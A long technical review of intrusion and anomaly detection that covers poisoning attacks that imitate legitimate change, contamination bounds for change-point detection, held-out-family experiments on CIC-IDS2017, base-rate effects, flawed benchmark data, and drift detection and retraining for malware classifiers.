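Suppose an attacker's injected data exactly imitates a legitimate change, and a detector accepts the changed data as normal with probability p. It then misses the attack with probability p and raises a false alarm on the legitimate change with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An adaptive detector that has fully followed the change has p = 1, a frozen detector has p = 0, and a coin toss has p = ½. Neither a larger model nor a drift detector lowers the total, because both work on the same stream. Waiting helps only if the attacker eventually fails to keep up the imitation.

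If the imitation is imperfect, let δ be the total variation distance between the two worlds, which is the most that the probability of any set of outcomes differs between them. The two error probabilities then add up to at least 1 − δ, so they total at least 0.8 when δ = 0.2.

The argument assumes that the attacker can reproduce everything the detector records. If the office also logged file names, the intruder would have to fake those too, which would make the attack harder. The argument does not assume that the two worlds are equally likely. If only one in 1,000 such increases is an attack, accepting the increase does less harm on average than blocking it, as long as a theft does less than 999 times the harm of wrongly blocking an honest upload. But that frequency also has to come from outside the stream.

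*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) separates attacks that insert individual corrupted points from those that insert a coherent false pattern. The attack in the hostile world is of the second kind. Such attacks can also hide a legitimate change so that the model fails to adapt.

### When the attacker controls part of the stream

An attacker who supplies only some of the data has less freedom. Li and Yu (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, describe this case with a contamination model, in which observation i comes from the distribution

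(1 − νᵢ)Fᵢ + νᵢHᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the distribution of harmless data, and Hᵢ is any distribution the attacker chooses, which may differ at every step. The attacker's share of the data, νᵢ, never exceeds a limit ν below one half. The defender wants to detect changes in the mean of Fᵢ.

An attacker can hide some changes completely. Suppose 50 of every 100 harmless connections are encrypted, and this later rises to 60. For every 100 harmless connections, the attacker adds 10 encrypted ones before the change and 10 unencrypted ones after it. The defender counts 60 encrypted and 50 unencrypted connections throughout, and the attacker supplies only 10 of every 110, or 9.1 per cent. In general, an attacker who supplies a fraction ν of the data can hide any change whose total variation distance is at most ν/(1 − ν), the same ratio as the ceiling on displacement for the mean-and-radius detector.

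An attacker needs a larger share of the traffic to forge this change in an otherwise clean stream. If 50 of every 100 harmless connections are still encrypted, the attacker must add 25 encrypted connections per 100 to raise the encrypted proportion to 60 per cent. The attacker then supplies 25 of every 125 connections, or 20 per cent, and the two-worlds argument applies exactly.

Li and Yu work out how large a jump in the mean must be for reliable detection. Let κ be the size of the jump, σ a limit on the standard deviation of harmless data, n the number of observations and L the shortest stretch between changes. Ignoring constant factors, no algorithm can guarantee to find the changes unless

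κ/σ > √max(ν, log(n)/L)

Without an attacker, the defender can detect smaller jumps by averaging over longer stretches, which removes noise. An attacker adds the ν term, which remains however long the defender waits. The proof shows that, in the worst case, an attacker can hide any jump smaller than 2σ√ν, which is about 0.45 standard deviations when ν is 5 per cent and 0.89 when it is 20 per cent.

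This worst case arises only when harmless data include rare extreme values that the attacker can imitate. If the defender knows that harmless data follow a bell-shaped distribution with a fixed width, an attacker who controls 5 per cent of the data can hide a jump of only about 0.13 standard deviations. Assuming a shape for harmless data therefore helps the defender only if the assumption is correct.

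Li and Yu's algorithm compares the means of neighbouring windows, using robust estimates that reduce the influence of extreme values. It works above a threshold of the same order as the limit. In one test, they altered 100 of the first 1,000 daily air-pollution readings from Beijing and 50 of the later ones. Their algorithm still found the same two changes as in the original data, while competing methods missed both and reported a false one. In simulations where the competing methods also found the right changes, Li and Yu's algorithm was less precise about when they occurred.

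Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, study the same problem for a defender who must decide as data arrive. Suppose the defender limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent. For jumps below the contamination threshold, there are cases in which any such method has at least a 95 per cent chance of never raising an alarm. For moderate jumps above the threshold, the detection delay is proportional to 1/κ², where κ is the size of the jump, so halving the jump roughly quadruples the delay.

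Beyond a certain size, larger jumps no longer shorten the delay, because a few extreme values could all come from the attacker. If the attacker supplies 5 per cent of observations, the probability that three independent observations in a row are all the attacker's is 0.000125. If the share is 30 per cent, it takes six in a row to bring that probability below one in 1,000.

These results assume that the attacker's points are mixed randomly into the stream. On a real network, an attacker can send them in one burst, and Li and Yu acknowledge that a cluster of corrupted points next to a change would do more damage. Their main algorithm and that of Tang and colleagues also need ν as an input, which the defender can't estimate from the stream without making assumptions about what the attacker sends.

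### How fast normal data may change

Detecting a jump is a different problem from following a gradual change. *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements* (Helmbold and Long, 1994) studies a learner that predicts yes or no for each example and is then told the correct answer. The correct rule can change slightly between examples. The speed of this change, Δ, is the probability that the old and new rules disagree about a random example.

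Their algorithm picks the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on a recent window of examples. Learning a fixed rule to an error rate of ε takes roughly d/ε examples, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of the complexity of the family of rules. While the learner collects them, the correct rule moves by about Δd/ε. This has to stay below ε, which gives

Δ < ε²/d

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Helmbold and Long prove that for two common families of rules no algorithm can tolerate a speed above a constant times this value. Halving the error rate therefore requires change to be four times slower. With d = 10 and a target error of 1 per cent, the rule may change for only about one example in 100,000 at each step, again ignoring constants.

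Their learner gets a correct label after every prediction and faces no corrupted data, so an anomaly detector has a considerably harder task. The detector can follow normal data accurately only if the data change slowly, and slow change produces small movements that an attacker can hide or forge.

A simple calculation puts both problems together. Suppose that a defender estimates a moving mean from the last m observations, and that the mean moves by v per observation. The error is then roughly

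σ/√m + mv/2 + b

The terms stand for noise, lag and the attacker's influence, b. If the mean moves by one standard deviation in 10,000 observations, the best window has about 460 observations, and noise and lag together come to 0.07σ. An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the observations can make two means 0.45σ apart look identical, so the worst-case b is at least 0.22σ, whatever the window size.

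Recent theory mostly treats these terms separately. *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points* (2026) separates tracking error into initial error, noise and movement of the target. For a simple model, it proves a minimum error that holds even for estimators that use future observations. Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, study corruption without a moving target. They bound the learner's excess loss relative to any fixed solution over T steps, and the bound grows with √T + k, where k measures total corruption. If an attacker corrupts a constant share of the steps, k grows in proportion to T, so the bound on average excess loss per step no longer shrinks to zero.

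Tang and colleagues study corrupted data with a single sudden change, and Hu and Duan's guarantees cover corruption in a series of datasets that share the same true parameters. Neither result covers normal data that keep changing while an attacker keeps injecting data.

### Information that breaks the tie

Information from outside the data stream can distinguish legitimate change from an attack even if both produce identical streams. Suppose that 95 per cent of legitimate changes have an entry in the company's maintenance records, and that attackers manage to forge or exploit such an entry in 10 per cent of attacks. A detector that accepts only changes with an entry will reject 5 per cent of legitimate changes and accept 10 per cent of attacks. These error rates add up to 15 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for any detector that uses the stream alone. Each kind of outside information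 requires its own assumption, in this case that attackers can seldom forge or exploit an entry.

| Information | What it could show about the uploads | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent the data | Files come from many employees' accounts, not from one machine | An attacker cannot cheaply create or take over accounts |
| A known cause | The office has a purchase order and an installation schedule | The attacker cannot alter the records or hide behind a real change |
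| Human labels | A technician opens the files and finds padding | The person can recognise the attack, and the attacker cannot choose what the person checks |
| Trusted reference data | A protected inventory lists what the folders now contain | The inventory is free of attacker influence and recent enough to cover the change |
| Agreement among independent sources | Other offices with the same system show similar growth | The attacker controls only a minority of sources, and honest change affects most of them |

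A defender who knows who sent each request can directly limit an attacker's share of the total weight in training. A service that weights its 1,000 customers equally holds an attacker with 20 accounts to 2 per cent, however many requests those accounts send. It can also ignore unreliable senders. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) shows that above a certain corruption rate, an adversary can make a sample carry no information about the quantity of interest. The smaller the difference the defender wants to measure, the lower this rate is.

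Human labels are weak against poisoning when the injected points are harmless in themselves. For example, an attacker can send e-mails that give sensible advice using the words of a planned spam message, and an honest reviewer will label them harmless. To catch such points, the reviewer has to judge where the data came from or what they are for. Even when injected points are recognisable on sight, a defender who checks at random needs to check 299 items for a 95 per cent chance of finding one if they make up 1 per cent of the stream.

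Some formal results support the value of trusted reference data. In *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), an adversary corrupts a share η of a labelled sample. A learner that knows the true distribution of the unlabelled inputs can still reach an error of about η, partly by checking the sample for shifts away from that distribution. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) gives a test that compares suspect data with clean data, but leaves open the minimum amount of clean data such tests need. Both methods treat the clean distribution as fixed. After a legitimate change, the old reference data differ from the new normal data just as they would from poisoned data, so the defender must collect new trusted data.

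Agreement among sources is much weaker evidence when the sources are not independent. If an attacker has an independent 10 per cent chance of compromising each of five sources, the chance of controlling at least three is about 0.9 per cent. If all five use the same supplier's software, so that a flaw that compromises one compromises them all, the chance is 10 per cent, the same as for a single source.

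## Experiments on catching unseen attacks

Researchers simulate unseen attacks by keeping known attacks out of the training data, since no experiment can use an attack that nobody has seen. If a detector learns only from normal data, every attack in the test is new to it. A supervised classifier learns from labelled examples of both normal traffic and attacks, so researchers remove a whole family of attacks, such as port scans, train the classifier on the rest, and measure how much of the missing family it flags. They repeat this for each family. Removing only some of the port scans would test whether the classifier recognises variants of an attack it knows.

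The researchers must also fix the false positive rate, because any detector catches more attacks if it flags more events. For a rate of 1 per cent, they score a sample of normal events kept out of training and set the threshold at the score that only 1 per cent of those events exceed.

Many studies instead report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random attack gets a higher anomaly score than a random harmless event. A high AUROC does not guarantee a useful detector. Suppose 10 per cent of harmless events score higher than every attack and the other 90 per cent score lower than every attack. The AUROC is then 0.9, but the detector catches no attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent.

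### Early experiments

*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) monitored system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. The detector learns which calls normally follow each other within a short window. With a window of four calls, it records which calls may come one, two and three places after each call, such as "open". In a new run, any pair missing from the record counts as a mismatch. In the paper's worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produces 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22 per cent.

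The record for the mail program sendmail came from 112 specially written messages, which produced more than 1.5 million calls but only about 1,500 entries. In tests with real attacks and a window of six calls, an attack that can give a local user full control of the machine produced 4.1 per cent mismatches, and four runs of a buffer overflow attack produced between 1.5 and 4.2 per cent. An attack through an old mail alias produced only 0.3 per cent. A configuration mistake in which two accounts keep forwarding mail to each other produced 1.8 per cent, so no threshold on this percentage could catch the alias attack without also flagging the mistake.

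Forrest and colleagues did not set a threshold or measure a false positive rate. They kept adding new patterns to the record until their normal messages produced no mismatches, and they had not yet tried the method on a busy mail server. They also expected it to miss an intruder who uses someone else's account, because the monitored programs then behave as usual.

PAYL, a detector that a group at Columbia University published in 2004, examined the contents of network packets. For each service and packet length, it learned how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs and how much that frequency varies. It then measured how far a new packet lay from these averages, much as the mean-and-radius detector does. Its designers trained it on attack-free weeks of the 1999 DARPA data, a set of artificial network recordings made for the US Defense Department's research agency. The test weeks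 contained 97 attacks that a detector of this kind could have noticed. The best version caught 57 of them, with a false positive rate below 1 per cent on every service. On web traffic it caught nearly all the attacks at a rate of about 0.1 per cent, but it did worse on e-mail, whose contents vary more. PAYL had not seen the attacks in training, but its designers knew of them and chose one of its settings because it gave the best result on this dataset.

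Mirsky and colleagues (2018) built Kitsune, which divides 115 traffic statistics among several small autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it. It reconstructs unfamiliar traffic less accurately than familiar traffic, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Another autoencoder combines the errors from the small ones. Mirsky and colleagues trained Kitsune on the opening, attack-free part of each recording and then tested it on nine attacks, mostly on a network of surveillance cameras. Kitsune performed about as well as slower methods that process a whole recording at once, and it could run on a cheap single-board computer.

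### Holding out whole families

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) compared supervised classifiers with detectors trained only on normal data. It used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, which contains five days of traffic recorded on a test network. Each event is a flow, which summarises one connection in 82 measurements. Of the four classifiers, two (a random forest and XGBoost) combine many decision trees, and two are neural networks. The detectors are an autoencoder and an isolation forest, which scores a flow by how easily random splits separate it from the rest.

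The table shows the percentage of flows each system caught from an attack family missing from its training data, at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, averaged over five runs. DoS attacks try to overload a server, and DDoS attacks do so from many machines at once.

| Unseen family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer | Isolation forest | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
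| DoS | 98.8 | 97.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| DDoS | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 | 5.8 | 6.9 | 61.0 | 17.9 |
| Password guessing | 57.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 | 28.5 | 17.6 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 | 16.3 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 76.2 | 40.2 | 25.8 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 4.6 |

All four classifiers caught at least 99.9 per cent of attacks from families they had trained on, so their detection rates were 24 to 77 percentage points lower on new families. The botnet and web attack rows are based on only 221 and 32 flows per run, and Zaro draws no conclusions from them.

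The detectors trained only on normal data did worst, although unseen attacks are the main reason for using them. The isolation forest flagged about 1 per cent of harmless flows but only 0.3 per cent of DoS flows and no DDoS flows. Its mean AUROC was still 0.88, because most attacks scored higher than most harmless flows but lower than the oddest 1 per cent of them. Normal traffic contains many strange but harmless flows, and an attack had to look stranger than nearly all of them to be flagged. Port scans looked that strange, and the isolation forest beat every classifier on them.

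Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random samples and starting conditions. The random forest caught more than 80 per cent of unseen port scans in two runs and about a quarter in the other three. The transformer caught 88 per cent of botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. A defender who trained only one such model would not know whether it could catch these attacks.

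Zaro repeated the classifier tests on a second set of recordings from 2018. The random forest caught 83 per cent of unseen families on average, XGBoost 71 per cent, and the convolutional network 28 per cent.

Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, reached a more favourable view of anomaly detectors. They used another reprocessed version of the 2017 recordings and held out two attacks. Heartbleed makes a server reveal the contents of its memory, and SQL injection inserts database commands into a web request. The table shows the false positive rate a defender would have to accept to catch 95 per cent of each attack.

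| System | Training data | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (DAE-LR) | Normal only | 0.08% | 34.4% |
| Autoencoder (DUAD) | Normal only | 1.9% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary neural network | Normal and known attacks | 99.4% | 0.55% |
| CLAD | Normal and known attacks | 0.73% | 0.33% |

The ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.07 on Heartbleed, which means it usually rated Heartbleed as safer than harmless traffic. It did very well on SQL injection, probably because its training data included two other kinds of web attack. The autoencoders had the opposite pattern.

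Wilkie and colleagues' method, CLAD, does well on both. It trains a neural network to group normal flows tightly together and push known attacks away, then scores a new flow by its angular distance from the centre of the normal flows. This is in effect a mean-and-radius detector in the network's learned space. Known attacks help shape that space, but they don't define what counts as an attack.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Wilkie and colleagues did not test a random forest, the best system in Zaro's experiment. Their autoencoders have a good average largely because of Heartbleed, which Zaro excluded because the corrected data contain only 11 flows of it. CLAD's result is promising, but two attacks are a narrow basis for ranking methods.

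### How many alarms are real

A false positive rate of 1 per cent is common in these experiments but far too high for most networks. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, explained why using Bayes' theorem. Let π be the share of events that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

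πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

In the earlier example, about one event in 100,000 on the network is an attack. If a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, about one in a hundred of its alarms is real. Catching every attack would hardly change this. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.01 per cent would raise the share of real alarms to 9 per cent.

Axelsson imagined a small site with a million log records and two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention long before the share fell that low. Axelsson acknowledged that these frequencies were assumptions,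 but whenever attacks are rare, the false positive rate largely determines what share of alarms are real.

If one flow in 100,000 were an attack, Zaro's random forest would produce about 1,300 false alarms for each true one, and the isolation forest about 9,500. CLAD, if set to catch 95 per cent of the two held-out attacks, would still produce more than 500 false alarms for each true one.

Counting flows makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because one attack may produce thousands of flows. An operator who groups alarms by sender can still notice a port scan when the detector catches only a tenth of its flows. But grouping helps little when a detector flags an attack's flows less often than harmless ones, as the isolation forest did with DoS and DDoS.

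### Sommer and Paxson's challenge

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why machine learning had succeeded in product recommendation, text recognition and spam filtering but had made so little progress in real intrusion detection. Their main answer was that machine learning is good at finding things similar to what it has seen. An online shop recommends a book because similar customers bought it, and a spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail. An anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as anomalous. This closed-world assumption works if the examples cover nearly everything normal, which they seldom do on a network. Sommer and Paxson concluded that anomaly detection is probably better suited to finding variants of known attacks than new attacks, although it is usually promoted for finding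 new ones.

They also argued that finding unusual activity is not the same as finding attacks. They used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what a detector reports and what an operator needs to know. A detector may report that a machine sent an odd amount of data, but the operator wants to know whether somebody is stealing it. The answer depends partly on local policy, since heavy file sharing may break the rules at a bank but be routine in a student residence.

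Errors in intrusion detection are also unusually harmful. A false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage, while a bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm. Network traffic varies so much over short periods that a stable definition of normal is hard to find. Good tests are rare because real traffic is private, and the public datasets of the time were old and artificial. Finally, attackers adapt to the detector.

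The PAYL experiments illustrate the semantic gap. When its designers trained PAYL on August traffic to a university web server and tested it on September traffic, it flagged 1.3 per cent of packets, mainly because people had begun uploading PDF files during the student application season. More than 95 per cent of the other flagged packets were unusual. They included attacks by the Code Red II worm, but also requests of no interest to a security team, in which some privacy software had apparently changed the standard header "Referer" to "Weferer".

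A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that the software's maker has not yet fixed. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026) notes that such an attack may involve no unusual behaviour, and that detectors advertised as catching zero-day attacks often detect unusual behaviour, whether or not anyone is exploiting a new vulnerability.

Later experiments largely support the claim about variants, at least for supervised classifiers. Zaro altered known attacks by changing measurements that an attacker could plausibly control, usually by at most a factor of two. Even under the most damaging changes of this size, the classifiers caught between 91 and 99.7 per cent of the altered flows, compared with 23 to 76 per cent of flows from unseen families. In a 2021 study that Zaro cites, Sarhan and colleagues found that classifiers detected most unseen attack classes but failed on some whose features differed markedly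 from those of the training attacks. Detecting SQL injection but missing Heartbleed fits the same pattern.

But resemblance between attacks is hard to judge in advance. The neural networks caught every DDoS flow after training on DoS attacks, yet caught only about 4 per cent of DoS flows when the training data included DDoS attacks. The random forest caught more than half of the password guessing without any examples of it in the training data. The autoencoders found Heartbleed at low false positive rates although their training data contained no attacks. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Sommer and Paxson's claim. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack if the attack is unusual in the features it measures, but the experiments give little reason to expect that most attacks will be.

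### Narrower scope, better features and several layers

Sommer and Paxson wanted researchers to keep using machine learning, but to choose a specific threat and a narrow task so that the designer can explain why attacks should look different from normal activity. The early experiments fit this advice. Forrest and colleagues modelled individual programs that do a limited range of things, and PAYL worked best on web requests, which are fairly regular. Kloft and Laskov's detector, which separated real exploits from normal requests very well before poisoning, also examined only web traffic. The drawback is that each narrow detector leaves most of the network for other defences to cover.

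Better features can matter more than a better learning method. In the experiment by Wilkie and colleagues, the detectors trained only on normal data used flow summaries and needed false positive rates of 22 to 66 per cent to catch 95 per cent of SQL injection attacks. The same attack is often obvious in the packet contents, because the request contains characters that normal requests do not. Rimmer and colleagues cite work in which Zeek, an open-source network monitor, detected such attacks effectively by examining the text of web requests. They explain that this option is disappearing because encryption hides the contents, inspecting every packet on a fast network takes too much computing power, and storing what people send invades their privacy. Flow summaries avoid these problems but omit the evidence that would make some attacks easy to find.

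Another reply is to use anomaly detection as one layer among several. PAYL's designers never meant it to work alone, and they noted that detectors based on packet headers had caught largely different attacks in the same data. Suppose two detectors each catch 60 per cent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, and their errors are independent. Raising an alarm when either one flags an event catches 84 per cent of attacks but nearly doubles the false alarms. Requiring both to flag the event catches only 36 per cent of attacks, but the false positive rate drops to 0.01 per cent. With one attack per 100,000 events, about 3.5 per cent of alarms are then real, compared with 0.06 per cent for either detector alone. In practice the gain is smaller because the errors are seldom independent: an unusual but harmless event often triggers both detectors.

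### What flawed test data do to the scores

The DARPA recordings of 1998 and 1999 were for years the standard test for intrusion detectors. Mahoney and Chan showed in 2003 that some attacks in the 1999 set were easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the attacks themselves. Every internet packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it can pass through. In this set, the counter values 126 and 253 appeared only in hostile traffic, while most background traffic had 127 or 254. A detector could therefore score well by using differences that came from how the engineers had connected the test machines. PAYL does not use packet headers, so this flaw does not explain its results. However, artificial traffic also tends to contain fewer of the unusual but harmless events that cause false alarms on a real network. Axelsson had already objected that developers in an earlier evaluation received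 training data very similar to the later test data, which made low false alarm rates easier to achieve.

CIC-IDS2017 replaced the DARPA sets in much of the research, but it also has problems. As Zaro recounts, Engelen and colleagues found systematic errors in how the original software grouped packets into flows and in how those flows were labelled. Lanvin and colleagues then showed that such errors substantially change the measured performance of detectors. For example, labelling harmless flows as attacks lowers the score of a detector that correctly accepts them and raises the score of one that has learned the labelling mistake.

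Duplicates are more likely to inflate a detector's scores. Even in the corrected release, Zaro removed about 385,000 of 2.1 million flows, nearly all of them exact copies of another flow with the same label. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data, a classifier can label the second correctly by memorising the first. Deleting exact copies only partly solves the problem, because flows from the same attack session are often almost identical and a random split puts some of them in both sets. Zaro therefore treats the near-perfect scores on known attacks as upper bounds. The scores on unseen families do not have this particular problem, because the whole family is missing from training.

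Published detection rates for the same recordings therefore differ widely. *An empirical analysis of zero-day vulnerabilities disclosed by the zero day initiative* (2025) cites an earlier study in which an autoencoder detected between 75 and 98 per cent of attacks in CIC-IDS2017, while Zaro's autoencoder averaged 4.6 per cent. The corrected data and the design of the two networks may explain some of the difference. The threshold could explain much of it, because an autoencoder with an AUROC of 0.9, like Zaro's, can reach high detection rates if the defender accepts enough false alarms.

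Comparing a detector with a simple method can also reveal that a test is too easy. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) reports that a basic statistical rule applied to the number of packets per time interval detected one of the attacks in Kitsune's data, an infection by the Mirai botnet, at least as well as Kitsune's ensemble of autoencoders. The infection was so conspicuous that the test could not establish whether the more complicated detector was worth using.

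Random splits also hide the effect of time. Zaro trained three of the classifiers on the earliest 70 per cent of each kind of traffic and tested them on the latest 30 per cent. The false positive rate rose from about 1 per cent to between 1.4 and 1.6 per cent, even though the recordings covered only five days.

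## Experiments on legitimate change: frozen detectors against updated ones

Over several years, frozen detectors can lose far more accuracy than Zaro's classifiers did in five days, and some end up doing worse than guessing. Updating recovers much of the loss in most experiments, but it usually requires someone to supply labels, and a badly designed update can do more harm than not updating.

### Testing on later years

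In *AnoShift*, Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) used traffic that reached 348 honeypots at Kyoto University between 2006 and 2015. A honeypot is a decoy computer that offers no real service, so nearly everything sent to it is hostile. They trained eleven kinds of detector on data from 2006 to 2010 and measured AUROC separately on unused data from the same years, data from 2011 to 2013, and data from 2014 and 2015. The table shows four of the eleven. DeepSVDD trains a neural network to place normal data close to a centre, and COPOD looks for values in the extreme tails of each measurement.

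| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| COPOD | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

In 2014 and 2015, none of the eleven detectors did noticeably better than guessing, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. DeepSVDD, the best detector until 2013, rated a random harmless connection as more suspicious than a random attack about two times in three in those years. Dragoi and colleagues found that the attacks of 2014 and 2015 resembled the normal traffic of the training years, while normal traffic had changed. One likely cause is that internet address lookups grew from 4 per cent of the traffic in 2013 to 37 per cent in 2014.

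These figures probably exaggerate what would happen in an office. About 90 per cent of the connections in the dataset count as attacks, and the few harmless ones are an odd sample of normal activity because they went to decoys. But the data show that a detector can work well for three years after training and then fail abruptly.

In malware research, the way researchers split their data long hid this kind of decline. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) noted in *TESSERACT* that published Android malware classifiers had F1 scores of up to 0.99. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malware) and recall (the share of malware that the classifier flags). Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended study of the same name, repeated the analysis on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, about a tenth of them malware. When they mixed apps from all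 five years before splitting them into training and test sets, the well-known classifier Drebin had an F1 of 0.85. When they trained it on apps from 2014 and tested it month by month on the next four years, its F1 averaged 0.50, falling from 0.72 in the first year to 0.39 in each of the last two.

Mixing the years helps because the training data then contain at least one member of nearly every malware family in the test. A neural network using the same features did no better over the whole period, falling from 0.84 to 0.49. Two other classifiers declined less. One for Windows programs averaged 0.80 over 21 months, and one for PDF files averaged 0.97 over ten weeks.

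Drebin's early losses came mostly from missed malware, since its precision held steady for two years while its recall fell. A detector trained only on normal data should be less exposed to this problem, but it is not fully immune. Han, Wang and colleagues, who published an updating method called OWAD in 2023, argue that anomaly detection is immune to changes in attacks because it never learns what attacks look like. On the honeypot data, however, the attacks moved into the region that the detectors had learned as normal.

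### How drift detectors work

An operator who cannot label everything needs to know when the data have changed and which samples to inspect. CADE, a drift detector by Yang, Guo and colleagues, measures a sample's distance to a class centre in a learned space. It trains an autoencoder to compress labelled samples, for instance of several malware families. According to *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024), the autoencoder must learn to reconstruct each sample from its compressed form, while placing samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes at least a set margin apart.

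CADE then averages the compressed training samples of each class to get its centre, and finds the median distance d̃ of those samples from it. For a new sample at distance d, the anomaly score is

|d − d̃| / s

where s is a scale computed from the training distances. If the median distance is 2 and the scale is 0.5, a sample at distance 5 scores 6. A sample far from the centres of all known classes counts as drifting, and CADE passes the most distant ones to a person for labelling. Attackers can also target this calculation, and *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tests such attacks.

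Transcend and its successor Transcendent, which Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) present in *Transcending Transcend*, ask instead how unusual a sample is for the class that a classifier has assigned to it. They need a nonconformity score, which is any number that grows as a sample becomes less like the rest of its class. The method compares the new sample's score with those of training samples of that class, and computes

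p = (number of training samples with an equal or higher score) / (number of training samples)

Suppose a classifier labels an app harmless, and 30 of the 2,000 harmless training apps are at least as unusual as that app. Then p is 0.015. If the threshold for the harmless class is 0.05, Transcendent rejects the verdict and quarantines the app until somebody examines it.

Barbero and colleagues set the thresholds on held-out training samples, for which the correct answers are known. They search for the pair, one for malware and one for harmless apps, that gives the highest F1 on accepted verdicts while rejecting fewer than 15 per cent. The original Transcend got these p-values by retraining the classifier once for every training sample, which Barbero and colleagues estimate would have taken 1.9 years of processor time on their data. Getting them from a single held-out group of samples took 11.5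 hours.

Whether Transcendent rejects a wrong verdict depends heavily on the choice of nonconformity score. For Drebin, which separates malware from harmless apps with a flat boundary, the score is highest for apps close to the boundary. A new kind of malware that lands deep on the harmless side would therefore get a high p-value, and Transcendent would accept the wrong verdict. Early tests made drift easy to spot. The first evaluation of Transcend joined two separate collections of apps, and by Barbero and colleagues' measure, the training and test malware differed more than three times as much as they did in a set of apps that changed naturally over five years.

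Rejecting verdicts does not update the classifier. In Kan and colleagues' four-year test, Transcendent raised Drebin's average F1 only from 0.50 to 0.54 and quarantined about 29,000 apps, or one in seven. It raised the neural network's F1 more, from 0.49 to 0.61, but quarantined about 35,000 apps.

### Retraining and the price of labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain every month. Kan and colleagues compared full retraining with uncertainty sampling, which labels only the apps whose classifications are least certain.

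| Share of new apps labelled each month | Labels over four years | Average F1, Drebin | Average F1, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 5% | 10,052 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 25% | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| All | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

Labelling 1 per cent gives nearly half the benefit of labelling everything. Even full retraining does not bring Drebin back to 0.85, probably because some new malware always arrives before the next retraining.

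Kan and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 samples a day by hand. Labelling a quarter of the apps in this experiment would mean labelling 34 a day, and labelling all of them would mean 138, so such a company could label a quarter but not all. But the experiment used a small sample from an archive of more than 22 million apps. A company that receives far more apps than the experiment used could label only a much smaller share.

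### Updating a model of normal traffic

Choosing samples is harder for an anomaly detector than for a classifier, because a sample that looks unusual may be an attack or a new kind of normal activity. *Mateen* (Alotaibi and Maffeis, 2024) describes a system for updating network-traffic autoencoders and compares it with OWAD and a frozen autoencoder.

Mateen collects traffic in batches of 50,000 flows. It computes each flow's reconstruction error and uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare these errors with those of the most recent trusted normal data. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If, say, 80 per cent of the old errors but only 65 per cent of the new ones lie below some value, the gap is at least 15 percentage points. At this batch size, a gap of about 0.9 points is enough to signal a shift.

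The test was too sensitive to save much work. In a run that labelled 250 flows after each signal, Mateen needed 7,250 labels for 29 batches of one dataset and 26,750 for 107 batches of another, so it signalled a shift in every batch. A burst of attacks can also trigger the test, so a person still has to find out what has changed.

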